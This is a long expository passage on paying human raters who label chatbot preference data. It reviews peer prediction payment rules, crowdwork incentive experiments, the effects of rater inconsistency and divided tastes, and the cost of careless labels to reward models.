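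Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, they found 44 cases where the same person scored the same response to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave a chatbot's standard greeting in reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classify the first case as a non-attitude and the second as a constructed preference, since a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

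They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the figures don't show how common either type is. They also looked at pairs of prompts that they judged to have the same meaning in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. The same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

Scores like these may exaggerate the problem for preference labels. A rater could score an answer 87 one day and 54 the next and still prefer it to the alternative on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences between two concrete answers, particularly when one is clearly better. They worry more about value judgements, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

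Carelessness could also explain the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items. They add that inconsistency depends on the wording and the type of content, which random inattention would not explain. But a rater who reads only when the answer is obvious would also pass the checks and be consistent only on clear items.

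An experiment could help separate the explanations by paying some raters more for consistency. If they contradicted themselves as often as the other raters, lack of effort would be a less likely cause. An improvement would be harder to interpret, because the raters might have read more carefully or just adopted a rule.

Removing inconsistent raters can also change the resulting labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The consistent raters may have had firmer views, but someone who scored every prompt 100 would also be perfectly consistent and raise the average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

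Consistency checks also miss raters who interpret the criteria differently from the company. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their labels will conflict even if both are careful and consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether groups of raters interpret them differently.

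Paying for consistency would penalize an honest rater who has no settled preference on some comparisons. Suppose she reads every comparison but has a settled view on only half. She matches her earlier label 95% of the time where her view is settled and 50% of the time where it isn't, for an average of 72.5%. A rater who reads half the comparisons and flips a coin on the rest gets the same score. More reading would not help the honest rater, but always picking the longer answer when she was unsure would raise her score to 97.5%.

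The company could let raters say they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change sharply when people can answer "I don't know". An honest rater who had no preference could then say so, but a careless one could also choose that option every time and be perfectly consistent without any effort.

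## Agreement payments for comparisons and rankings

When a rater prefers one chatbot answer to another, her choice helps predict how other people will judge those answers. If she prefers answer A to answer B, A is probably good and B is probably poor, so a third answer to the same prompt, C, is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, base a payment rule on this pattern. The rule needs no known correct judgments, and each rater has to compare only one pair. It also allows for comparisons that are related because they share an answer, whereas rules such as Dasgupta and Ghosh's assume interchangeable items.

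### A bonus for one match and a penalty for another

Suppose rater i compares A with B, colleague j compares C with B, and colleague k compares C with A. Each report s is 1 if the rater prefers the answer named first and −1 if she prefers the other. Rater i then receives

sᵢsⱼ − sᵢsₖ

points. She gains by matching j and loses by matching k.

The rule relies on *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if more than half of people would prefer X to Y, and more than half would prefer Y to Z, the share who would prefer X to Z must be larger than both of those shares. The Bradley-Terry model has this property.

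Suppose the best of three answers beats the middle one in 75% of careful comparisons, the middle one beats the worst in 75%, and the best beats the worst in 90%. A careful rater then picks the better answer 80% of the time, averaged over the three pairs, as in the opening example. Before reading, she thinks all six orders of the answers are equally likely. The table shows what she should expect from her colleagues after she reads A and B and prefers A.

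| Colleagues' reports | Chance | Points if she reports A | Points if she reports B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C beats B, A beats C | 29.6% | 2 | −2 |
| C beats both | 29.6% | 0 | 0 |
| C loses to both | 29.6% | 0 | 0 |
| B beats C, C beats A | 11.3% | −2 | 2 |

She expects 0.37 points for an honest report and −0.37 for the opposite. She loses points only when the three reports form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and an honest report makes that less likely.

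Chen, Feng and Yu prove that the rule is *symmetrically strongly truthful*. This means that honest reporting is an equilibrium in which a rater strictly loses by doing anything else. It also means that raters earn no more in any other equilibrium where they all follow the same strategy, and earn as much only in the one where everyone reports the opposite. The buyer doesn't need to know any of the probabilities, but other raters must compare both answers in every pair with the same third answer. This may require up to six times as many comparisons as the buyer originally planned.

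The theorem assumes that raters judge by the same standard, apart from random error, and base their reports only on that judgement. Raters who all picked the longer answer would never contradict one another and would score 0.67 points without reading the answers.

A weaker kind of transitivity is not enough. Suppose the best answer beats the middle one 90% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 90% of the time, but the best beats the worst only 60% of the time. This could happen if adjacent answers differ by one obvious error, while the best and worst differ so much in style that raters choose between them mostly by taste. An honest rater would then lose 0.21 points on average, and would score higher by reporting the opposite of what she found.

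### What the rule pays for reading

Chen, Feng and Yu leave effort out of their model, but their formula shows what it would cost to pay for it. Let δ be the chance that C beats B, minus the chance that C beats A, given that the rater prefers A. In the example this is 59.2% − 40.8%, or about 0.183. If her colleagues read and report honestly, then

- an honest rater who reads expects 2δ points
- a rater who flips a coin expects zero.

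Each point must therefore be worth at least the cost of reading divided by 2δ. If reading costs $0.20, that is $0.20 / 0.367, or about $0.55. Shnayder and colleagues suggest scaling payments the same way for their own rule. To do this, the buyer must know the highest cost any rater might bear.

The payments also cannot fall below zero. Chen, Feng and Yu suggest adding one point to each payment, but a rater can lose two points, so the buyer must add two. At $0.55 a point, a rater who reads then earns $1.29 on average, and one who guesses earns $1.09. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule costs almost the same in the earlier example, at $1.31 for reading and $1.11 for guessing.

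Comparisons between close answers cost the buyer far more. If the better of two adjacent answers in the ranking wins only 55% of the time, and the best answer beats the worst only 60% of the time, reading earns 0.02 points. A point must then be worth $10, and with two points added, the buyer pays $20.20 to a rater who reads and $20 to one who guesses.

These figures assume that both colleagues read. As under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the payment per point must double if they read only half the time, and it is still an equilibrium for everyone to guess. Chen, Feng and Yu expect their rule to extend to a choice between working and not working, but say that more levels of effort would require further assumptions.

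### Trying the rule on sushi rankings

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on a Japanese survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They did not pay anyone. They treated the rankings as honest and calculated what each person would have earned, averaging over 100 random draws of three kinds of sushi and two other people.

The main test used 249 women of similar age and background, chosen to limit differences in taste. About 76% had a positive average payment, compared with about half when random answers replaced everyone's reports. Among all 5,000 people in the dataset, 78.5% had a positive average payment. The rule worked reasonably well even though the 249 women's combined preferences met the strong transitivity condition for only 69% of the possible sets of three items.

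The 249 women averaged only 0.137 points per comparison, so if each comparison took $0.20 worth of effort, a point would have to be worth about $1.46 to cover it. With two points added to each payment to prevent negative pay, the buyer would pay an average of $3.12 per comparison, and a guesser would average $2.92.

About 24% of the women would have earned nothing or lost money by being honest. Some of them were unlucky in the draws. If everyone had the same expected pay, luck would leave roughly 15% below zero, so some of the others probably had unusual tastes and would have earned more by reversing their answers.

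### Acyclic Peer Agreement

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, set out to cover both effort and honesty, in a model that makes the same assumptions as reward modelling in RLHF. They propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement and three properties that a good payment rule should have. Their abstract does not define the properties, but the names suggest the following:

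- *Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility*: raters cannot settle on answering without reading.
- *ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility*: honest reporting is an equilibrium, in a sense that depends on a quantity ω.
- *Effort competitiveness*: careful work pays at least as well as less careful work.

Manyika and colleagues write that they "hope to prove" their framework can satisfy all three, but they do not claim to have proved any of them. No later version with proofs appears to have come out.

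If pay depends only on raters' reports and reading takes effort, no payment rule can motivate a rater to read when nobody else does, so the first property cannot hold in its most literal sense. A rule could still pay raters less in the equilibrium where nobody reads than it pays for honest work.

### Paying for whole rankings

A company can also ask each rater to rank several answers. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay raters according to how closely their rankings agree. For each pair of answers, a rater gains a point if another rater puts the pair in the same order and loses a point if the other rater reverses it. Four answers form six pairs, so if two rankings differ on one pair, each rater scores 5 − 1 = 4. The number of pairs that two rankings order differently is their *Kendall tau distance*.

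Paying for plain agreement can reward a rater for reporting the more common answer, but not if neither order of a pair is more likely before anyone reads it. Her own judgement then tips the odds towards the order she found, and she should expect a colleague to agree. Chen and colleagues make three assumptions to guarantee this:

- No item looks better than another in advance.
- A rater's errors do not depend on how the items are labelled.
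- A rater is more likely to see two items in their true order than to see everything else the same but those two swapped.

Raters may differ in accuracy and may know more than they report, such as how much better one answer is than another, but they must all be trying to perceive the same underlying order.

Under these assumptions, honesty has the stochastic dominance property that Zhang and colleagues proposed for peer prediction. If the other raters are honest, a rater therefore does best by being honest too, even if she dislikes risk or her pay depends on a pass mark. The proof starts from a dishonest ranking and swaps neighboring items that she believes are in the wrong order. Each swap improves her chances of a high score, and the swaps end at her honest ranking. If raters rank different subsets of the items, the company must score each rater against one other rater chosen at random,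 because adding up scores against several can break the guarantee.

Despite the guarantee, raters could all submit the same fixed ranking and receive the maximum score. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater, so that a rule like "put the first one on top" produces different rankings for different raters. They prove that raters then earn the most when everyone ranks honestly, and that the only other strategy that pays as much is for everyone to reverse their ranking completely. They acknowledge that this fails if raters can coordinate on a feature of the items, such as the institution of a paper's author.

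Direct agreement is also cheaper than the bonus-penalty rule when two raters compare the same pair. In the 75–75–90 example, careful raters agree on 69% of pairs, so paying $1.05 for a match is enough to cover the $0.20 cost of reading. The average payment is $0.73 per comparison, compared with $1.29 under the bonus-penalty rule. The bonus-penalty rule is more useful when the company wants to spread its raters over as many different pairs as possible.

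Chen and colleagues tested their rule in simulations with 25 raters and 30 items, using two standard models of noisy ranking. Across the whole distribution of payments, honest raters earned more than raters who submitted random, constant or reversed rankings. As the number of items grew, the rule's score was more sensitive to noise in a rater's judgement than the six alternatives they tried, though several of those used only coarsened versions of the raters' information. The simulations show that the score can detect care, but they did not include a cost of effort, so they don't show how much a buyer would have to pay for that care.

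On the sushi data, the honest rankings generally earned more, but not at every point in the distribution. Average pay fell steadily as the researchers scrambled one person's ranking. People's tastes in sushi differ, so there is no reason to expect the three assumptions to hold exactly.

### A 70–30 split in taste

Both rules assume that a rater's own preference helps predict other people's preferences. This is reasonable when people judge which answer is more accurate, but less so when they want different things.

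Suppose a company shows raters three answers to the same question. A is concise, B is detailed and C is in between. Everyone knows that 70% of people prefer A to C and C to B, and that the other 30% rank them in the opposite order. The table shows the expected pay of a rater who prefers detail and compares A with B, before subtracting the cost of her effort. It uses the earlier prices of $1.11 for a match on the same pair and $0.55 a point under the bonus-penalty rule, with two points added.

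| Her report | Chance of matching a colleague | Pay for matching | Pay under the bonus-penalty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, which she prefers | 30% | $0.33 | $0.65 |
| A coin flip | 50% | $0.56 | $1.09 |
| A | 70% | $0.78 | $1.53 |

A rater in the minority earns less by being honest than by guessing, and she can more than double her pay by lying. Honest raters would still gain 0.32 points on average under the bonus-penalty rule, before the extra two points are added, because the majority's gains outweigh the minority's losses. Checking only average pay would therefore miss the problem.

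The damage grows if other minority raters do the same. Once they all report A, the company sees a unanimous preference for concise answers, and a rater who honestly reported B would match nobody. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to honest labels would give a gap of 0.85 between the two answers' scores, but with unanimous labels the best-fitting gap has no upper limit.

A minority rater gains by lying only if she knows or suspects that she is in the minority. Suppose raters know that taste is split 70–30 but not which way. A rater who prefers detail should think there is a 70% chance that most people do too. If she answers honestly, her chance of matching a colleague is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, so honesty is her best choice even if she is in the minority.

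A contributor may soon learn whether her taste is in the minority. If the same taste decides many comparisons and the company tells her after each one whether she matched, two more mismatches than matches would raise her estimated chance of being in the minority from 30% to 70%. She would then expect to earn more by reporting the option she doesn't prefer. The company could slow this by reporting only her total pay, but many people already know when their tastes are unusual.

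Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge the problem with the example of an early adopter of new phones who values innovation, but whose pay depends on two late adopters who value reliability. They also show that adjusting the scoring formula may not help. If their assumption about the order of items fails, they can construct a case in which a rater should expect a well-informed colleague to report the reverse of her own ranking. In that case, no fixed rule that scores her against that colleague and rewards agreement with the true order can make honesty an equilibrium.

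### Choosing whom to compare a rater with

A company could instead compare raters with people who share their tastes. Under the matching payment, a rater who prefers detail should report honestly if more than half of her group agrees with her. If reading takes $0.20 worth of effort and each match pays $1.11, at least 68% of the group must agree with her to make reading worthwhile, so sorting raters roughly by taste may not be enough.

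The company might find such groups by looking for raters whose past labels are similar. Agarwal and co-authors combine this kind of clustering with correlated agreement, which reduces the amount of data needed to learn the scoring tables, according to *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015). But minority raters who have been copying the majority would end up in the majority's group, so the company would need to form the groups from labels that raters gave before agreement affected their pay. It would also need another way to check that raters are careful, since those who always pick the longer answer would form their own group and agree with each other every time.

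The bonus-penalty rule can work with much weaker similarities. Chen, Feng and Yu also apply it to social networks, where it rewards a person for matching a friend and penalizes her for matching a stranger on the same question. Suppose she likes detailed answers, as do 45% of her friends and 30% of strangers. If she were paid only for matching a friend, she would hide her taste, because most of her friends don't share it. Under the bonus-penalty rule, she expects to gain 2 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 0.30 points by answering honestly and to lose 0.30 by lying.

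The friend must be more likely than the stranger to share the rater's taste, whichever taste she has. A fixed group in which 45% of raters like detail would not meet this condition. A member who preferred concise answers would match 55% of the group but 70% of outsiders, so she would gain by lying.

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the network version on data from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, in effect asking whether each user listened to Lady Gaga. 32% did. If everyone had answered honestly, 76% would have received positive payments, with an average of 0.37 points. The rule worked less well for the Beatles, with an average of 0.14. These averages don't show whether the minority who listened would have gained by being honest.

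Kong's rule works without finding similar people, because it rewards consistent disagreement as well as agreement. A minority rater is therefore not paid less for being honest, but she would earn the same by reversing every label.

These remedies assume that raters care only about their pay. A minority rater may also want the chatbot to suit her, and might exaggerate her preferences to influence it. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves that suitable charges, which depend on every rater's report, can make honest reporting a dominant strategy. These charges would be taxes or negative payments, which a labelling platform would struggle to collect.

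Asking a more specific question may remove some of the disagreement. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests collecting labels that include context and modelling differences in preference explicitly. If raters prefer detail when they imagine a beginner and brevity when they imagine an expert, the company could ask which answer would suit a beginner. Raters with different tastes might then agree 90% of the time, and agreement would again be a sign of care. But the company would learn what raters think beginners want, which may differ from what beginners would choose. And if the disagreement reflects political or moral values, describing the intended reader won't resolve it.

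## What happens when real people are paid

In experiments, people paid a flat fee still do a good deal of work, although a rater who cared only about money would read nothing. Adding a bonus increases their effort more on some tasks than on others.

### Effort under flat pay

Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test how pay affects work. Workers who were paid more per task completed more tasks, but the quality of their work was no higher. They also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them to do it better.

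In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found that higher pay can improve quality too. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos, for a base payment of $0.50. Some workers got only the base payment, some got an extra $1 however well they did, and some got the extra $1 only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found. Half the workers also learned that finding a single typo would guarantee their base payment.

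| Change in pay | Average change in typos found |
|---|---|
| $1 bonus for finding 75% (no guarantee) | +1.3 |
| $1 extra for everyone (no guarantee) | +1.3 |
| Guarantee added, no bonus | −1.5 |
| Guarantee added, $1 extra for everyone | −1.3 |

The guarantee mattered because buyers on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, in which case the worker loses the payment and her approval rating falls. So a worker on "flat" pay still has something to lose, and more if the fee is higher. Ho and colleagues suggest that Mason and Watts saw no such effect because the instructions in that study had already told workers how much was expected of them.

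The conditional bonus also cost less, averaging $0.97 per worker, including the base payment, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar.

### How large a bonus, and for what

In a follow-up with 451 workers, workers found 1.4 more typos on average for each extra dollar of bonus, but a bonus of five cents made little difference. This may explain why Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) found little variation in quality when they compared 14 payment schemes, since their bonuses were only $0.03 on top of $0.30. Of their four performance-based schemes, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers had a significant effect.

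*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. But the smallest bonus was already four times the base payment of one cent, and every group was offered a bonus, so the experiment could not show the effect of offering one at all.

Within limits, the threshold for earning the bonus mattered less than the size of the bonus. Workers who had to find 25% of the typos that others found caught 1.1 more typos than workers offered no bonus, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Those who had to find 75% caught 1.2 more. A threshold of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

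The wording of the pass mark had a larger effect. There were 20 typos, so "25%" and "5" were the same pass mark, but workers given the percentage found 1.9 more typos than workers given the number. Those given the percentage did not know the total, so they may have aimed high to be safe, like the rater who reads more when a short test makes her score uncertain.

### Tasks where trying harder doesn't help

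The same $1 bonus did nothing for two other kinds of work.

| Task | Workers | Improvement with each extra minute spent | Effect of a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | 0.42 more typos found | 1.3 more typos found |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | 800 invited | 0.17 more right answers | Better than any flat payment |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | Not significant | Not significant |
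| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | Not significant | Not significant |

Workers on flat pay already transcribed 95% of the handwriting correctly, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75% of the speech right, but bonuses with three different pass marks did not raise that figure, probably because workers were already writing down what they could make out.

Ho and colleagues recommend running a pilot with flat pay to see whether workers who take longer do better work. The result is only a rough guide, since slow workers may differ from fast ones in other ways. The method is also hard to apply to preference labels, because the company needs a measure of quality to compare with the time spent. Extra time can do little to improve labels on clear comparisons, and close comparisons have no right answer to score the labels against.

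### Players who learn to agree

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people in peer prediction find the equilibria that pay them for saying nothing useful. The 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers played in fixed groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, every player secretly received a candy, either M&M's or gummy bears, from a house that gave out the two kinds in one of two known proportions. The players then reported which candy they had, and each player's payment depended on everyone's reports.

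| Players | Pay per round if all are honest | Pay per round if all give the same report | What happened by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | All reported M&M's in 46% of games |
| Three | $0.98 | $1.50 (either) | All reported gummy bears in 36% of games |
| Four | $0.90 | $0.80 | Fewer than 5% of games settled on a three-to-one split |
| Four | $0.50 | $0.15 | Fewer than 2% of games settled on one report |

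Workers settled on honesty in at most about 5% of games under the first two rules, and in none under the last two. But when workers played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, two-thirds of them told the truth throughout.

The last rule is relevant to later designs such as Dasgupta and Ghosh's, which are attractive because honest work is the best-paid equilibrium. Paying little for uniform reports got rid of them, but it did not make players honest. Many players seemed to report more or less at random. They averaged $0.57 a round, more than they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

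Honesty might fare better in labelling work than it did in this experiment. Players received their information without effort, so they didn't need to be paid for effort. They also saw a summary of the other players' reports after every round, which helped them coordinate, and were told in the tutorial that any claim was acceptable. In another 2014 experiment, by Faltings and co-authors, simple scoring rules encouraged effort, and workers did not appear to coordinate on uninformative answers.

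### Paying for agreement when information takes work

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, tested a rule on people who had to work for their information. They showed each of 210 US students ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls. A coin toss had decided which box in each pair was the "actual" one, and the student had to guess which it was. Before guessing, a student could see one ball drawn from the actual box by counting the zeros in a grid of digits.

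One group received a flat £3.25. A second group gained 20p for each right pick and lost 20p for each wrong one. In the third group, each pick paid, in pence, the percentage of other students who chose the same box minus a percentage announced beforehand. If the announced percentage was 60% and 82% of the others chose the box, the student gained 22p. A popular answer therefore paid only if it was more popular than expected, which removed the usual reward for siding with the majority.

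Suppose one box holds 80 yellow and 20 blue balls, and the other holds 40 yellow and 60 blue. A yellow ball then has a two-thirds chance of being from the first box, and a blue ball has a three-quarters chance of being from the second. If everyone else counts the zeros and chooses the box their ball more likely came from, seeing a ball is worth 8p on average under both the bet and the accuracy payment.

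Students on flat pay did a substantial share of the counting. Paying for accuracy raised that share by 23 percentage points, and peer betting raised it by 16 (95% confidence interval 5 to 27). The bet may have had a smaller effect because it loses value when other people guess. If a quarter of the others skipped the counting and guessed in line with the announced percentages, the ball would be worth only 6p.

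Baillon and co-authors also used the bet in a UK survey about breaches of Covid-19 guidance in late 2020, with the previous week's rate as the announced figure. More people admitted to breaches with the bet than with flat pay. This was the expected direction, but because the true rate was unknown, the result does not prove that the answers were more accurate.

These experiments cover a small part of the theory. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 payment rules meant to make honesty an equilibrium and found limited and generally weak evidence for their effects on honesty. Most of the rules are too complex to explain easily to participants, which makes them hard to test.

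### Explaining the formula, or promising that honesty pays

Researchers have often not explained to participants how the scoring works. According to Baillon and colleagues, several studies told participants only that the scoring method came from a paper in the journal *Science* and rewarded the truth. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) did this when they asked psychologists about questionable research practices, and more of them admitted to such practices than in a control group. Telling participants that truth would be rewarded seems to have worked, but the experiment can't show whether the formula itself added anything, because participants never saw it.

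Understanding a formula can also help people exploit it. The candy players had to pass a quiz on the rules, and in the exit survey some said they had deliberately settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common candy. In the ball-drawing experiment, by contrast, the bet had the same effect when the analysis left out students who had misunderstood the payments.

None of these experiments compares the promise with the formula directly. A one-off survey also does not show how the promise can fail when a company employs raters for months. Under peer prediction, honesty pays best only while enough other raters are honest. If raters begin to follow a shared cue, the promise becomes false, and raters who compare their pay may find out.

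### Raters with an AI's advice on the screen

Holstein and colleagues measured how bonuses change people's use of an AI. They gave 180 Prolific participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, a participant could accept the AI's answer or choose to solve it themselves, which removed the AI's answer from the screen. The first group earned 6p for every right answer. The second earned 3p for a right answer and another 3p if they had chosen to solve the image. The third earned 3p for a right answer and another 6p if they had chosen to solve an image where the AI was unsure.

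| Group | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus for solving | 50% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Same bonus on every image | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answers but barely changed their accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as significant, but the differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance with 60 people in each group. The targeted bonus also slowed people down, so they probably gave fewer right answers in the five minutes than the group without a bonus (about 15 against 16).

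Some participants chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer. This happened 45% of the time when every image carried the same bonus and 17% of the time when there was no bonus. Some of these answers were honest, since the AI is often right, but participants also wrote that, to collect the bonus, they had chosen to solve images on which they agreed with the AI.

The earlier example of a rater with an AI shows why. A right label pays her $0.70, the AI is right 70% of the time, and she is right 80% of the time if she spends $0.20 on reading. Holstein and colleagues' formula sets the bonus at the cost of effort divided by her chance of being right, which is $0.25. Her expected gains are then

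- $0.49 if she accepts the AI's answer
- $0.56 if she reads and answers for herself
- $0.67 if she claims to answer for herself and copies the AI.

With the bonus, raters are better off reading than openly accepting the AI's answer, but they are better off still if they copy it and hide that they did. A company would need some way to tell hidden copying from reading, such as the planted errors described earlier. The experiment gave every rater the AI, so it does not measure how many raters consult a chatbot of their own.

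### Hourly pay and pay per task

Mercor, which supplies raters to AI developers, recommends hourly pay in an undated guide for its customers and says many of the leading labs it works with pay this way. It argues mainly that paying per task leads raters to rush, do the least work that will be accepted and skip the hard items. It also says per-task rates have to be renegotiated whenever the instructions change, which slows research.

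Mercor admits that raters paid by the hour have no incentive to work quickly. It suggests hiring people whose backgrounds are known, tracking their time with software and dealing with anyone whose speed is far from normal. It also describes mixed schemes, such as a bonus per task with a quality requirement or a limit on the paid time for each task. It warns that adjusting pay for quality requires an objective rating and will probably lead to disputes.

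Mercor is a vendor with a stake in this view. It takes a fixed percentage of what raters earn, so higher pay brings it more revenue. The guide has no data comparing label quality under the two systems, and it is not evidence of what other suppliers do.

The effect of hourly pay depends on what a rater gives up by making an effort. The models in the earlier sections imply that hourly pay, like any flat pay, gives her no reason to make one. But suppose the rater in the opening example values her time at $12 an hour, so the $0.20 it costs her to read a comparison is one minute of her time. At $0.30 per comparison, she earns $18 an hour by reading and $216 an hour by clicking every five seconds. At a flat $18 an hour, she earns the same either way. If time is the only cost of reading and she has to be at her desk anyway, she gives up nothing extra by reading. Hourly pay then removes the reward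 for rushing, as Mercor argues.

Hourly pay does not remove the strain of concentrating. A rater who finds reading tedious can let a minute pass and then click at random, and time-tracking software will record a normal speed. But the temptation to skip the reading is smaller than under pay per task, and conscience or a modest risk of being caught may be enough to overcome it.

Liu and colleagues describe expert checks as the industry's standard method of quality control. None of the experiments described above tested an incentive-compatible rule on raters in a production RLHF pipeline. The closest is the small Prolific study of golden questions.

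### The threat of losing the job

A flat fee can still motivate a rater who wants to keep her job. Suppose she labels 1,000 comparisons a week at $0.30 each. After accounting for her effort, she gains $100 a week if she reads them and $300 if she guesses. The company checks her work every week and dismisses her with probability q if she has been guessing. It never dismisses a careful rater.

If the project is equally likely to end in any week and lasts L weeks on average, she can expect another L − 1 weeks of work after the current one. Guessing this week saves her $200 but puts those weeks at risk, so she should read if

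q × (L − 1) × weekly gain from careful work ≥ $200.

| Chance of catching a guesser each week | Average project length needed at $0.30 | Average project length needed at $0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 21 weeks | 11 weeks |

When a contributor can be dismissed, a higher flat fee increases her effort because it makes the job more worth keeping. This fits the proofreading experiment, where an unconditional dollar improved the work of people who could be refused payment. A fee of $0.20 only just compensates her for the effort of reading, so no threat of dismissal would make her read.

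Short projects weaken the threat of dismissal. Mercor notes that labelling projects can be unpredictable in length and recommends hiring raters as contractors. A rater who expects the work to end soon loses little by being dismissed, unless her record follows her to the next job. Mechanical Turk's approval rating carries a worker's record from job to job, and a supplier that places raters on many projects could do the same.

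Dismissal depends on the same imperfect checks as a bonus. It is in effect a two-level contract in which the reward for passing is continued employment. If the check is poor, a rater who always picks the longer answer may keep her job while a careful rater with unusual tastes loses hers.

The company may need fewer incentives if it can select people who work carefully anyway. Two-thirds of candy players were honest for a flat payment, which suggests there are many such people, at least when they lose nothing by being honest. A paid trial period with close checks could help find them. But how a company pays also affects who applies, and at $0.30 a click the job is most attractive to people who intend to guess.

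### What careless labels cost the trained model

Liu and colleagues cite three papers from 2024, including one by Gao, Alon and Metzler, which found that a model trained on preference labels can become much worse when some labels are noisy or reversed. Developers have responded by filtering out suspect labels or by changing the training method so that it relies less on each one. *Label smoothing*, for example, might treat a recorded preference as 90% likely to be right instead of certain.

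If raters flip a coin on a known share of items, the company can correct for it on average. When half the labels are coin flips, an observed split of 65–35 implies that careful raters would split 80–20. But the correction doesn't restore the lost information, so the company would need nearly six times as many labels to estimate that split as precisely as it could with careful raters. For a true split of 60–40, it would need about four times as many.

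At $0.30 a label, the company would therefore spend at least $1.20 to match the information in one careful label. Under the cheapest bonus in the opening example, a careful label cost $0.53 on average, less than half as much.

Collecting more labels helps only if careless raters choose at random. If they pick the longer answer instead, collecting more of their labels reinforces the reward model's bias toward long answers.
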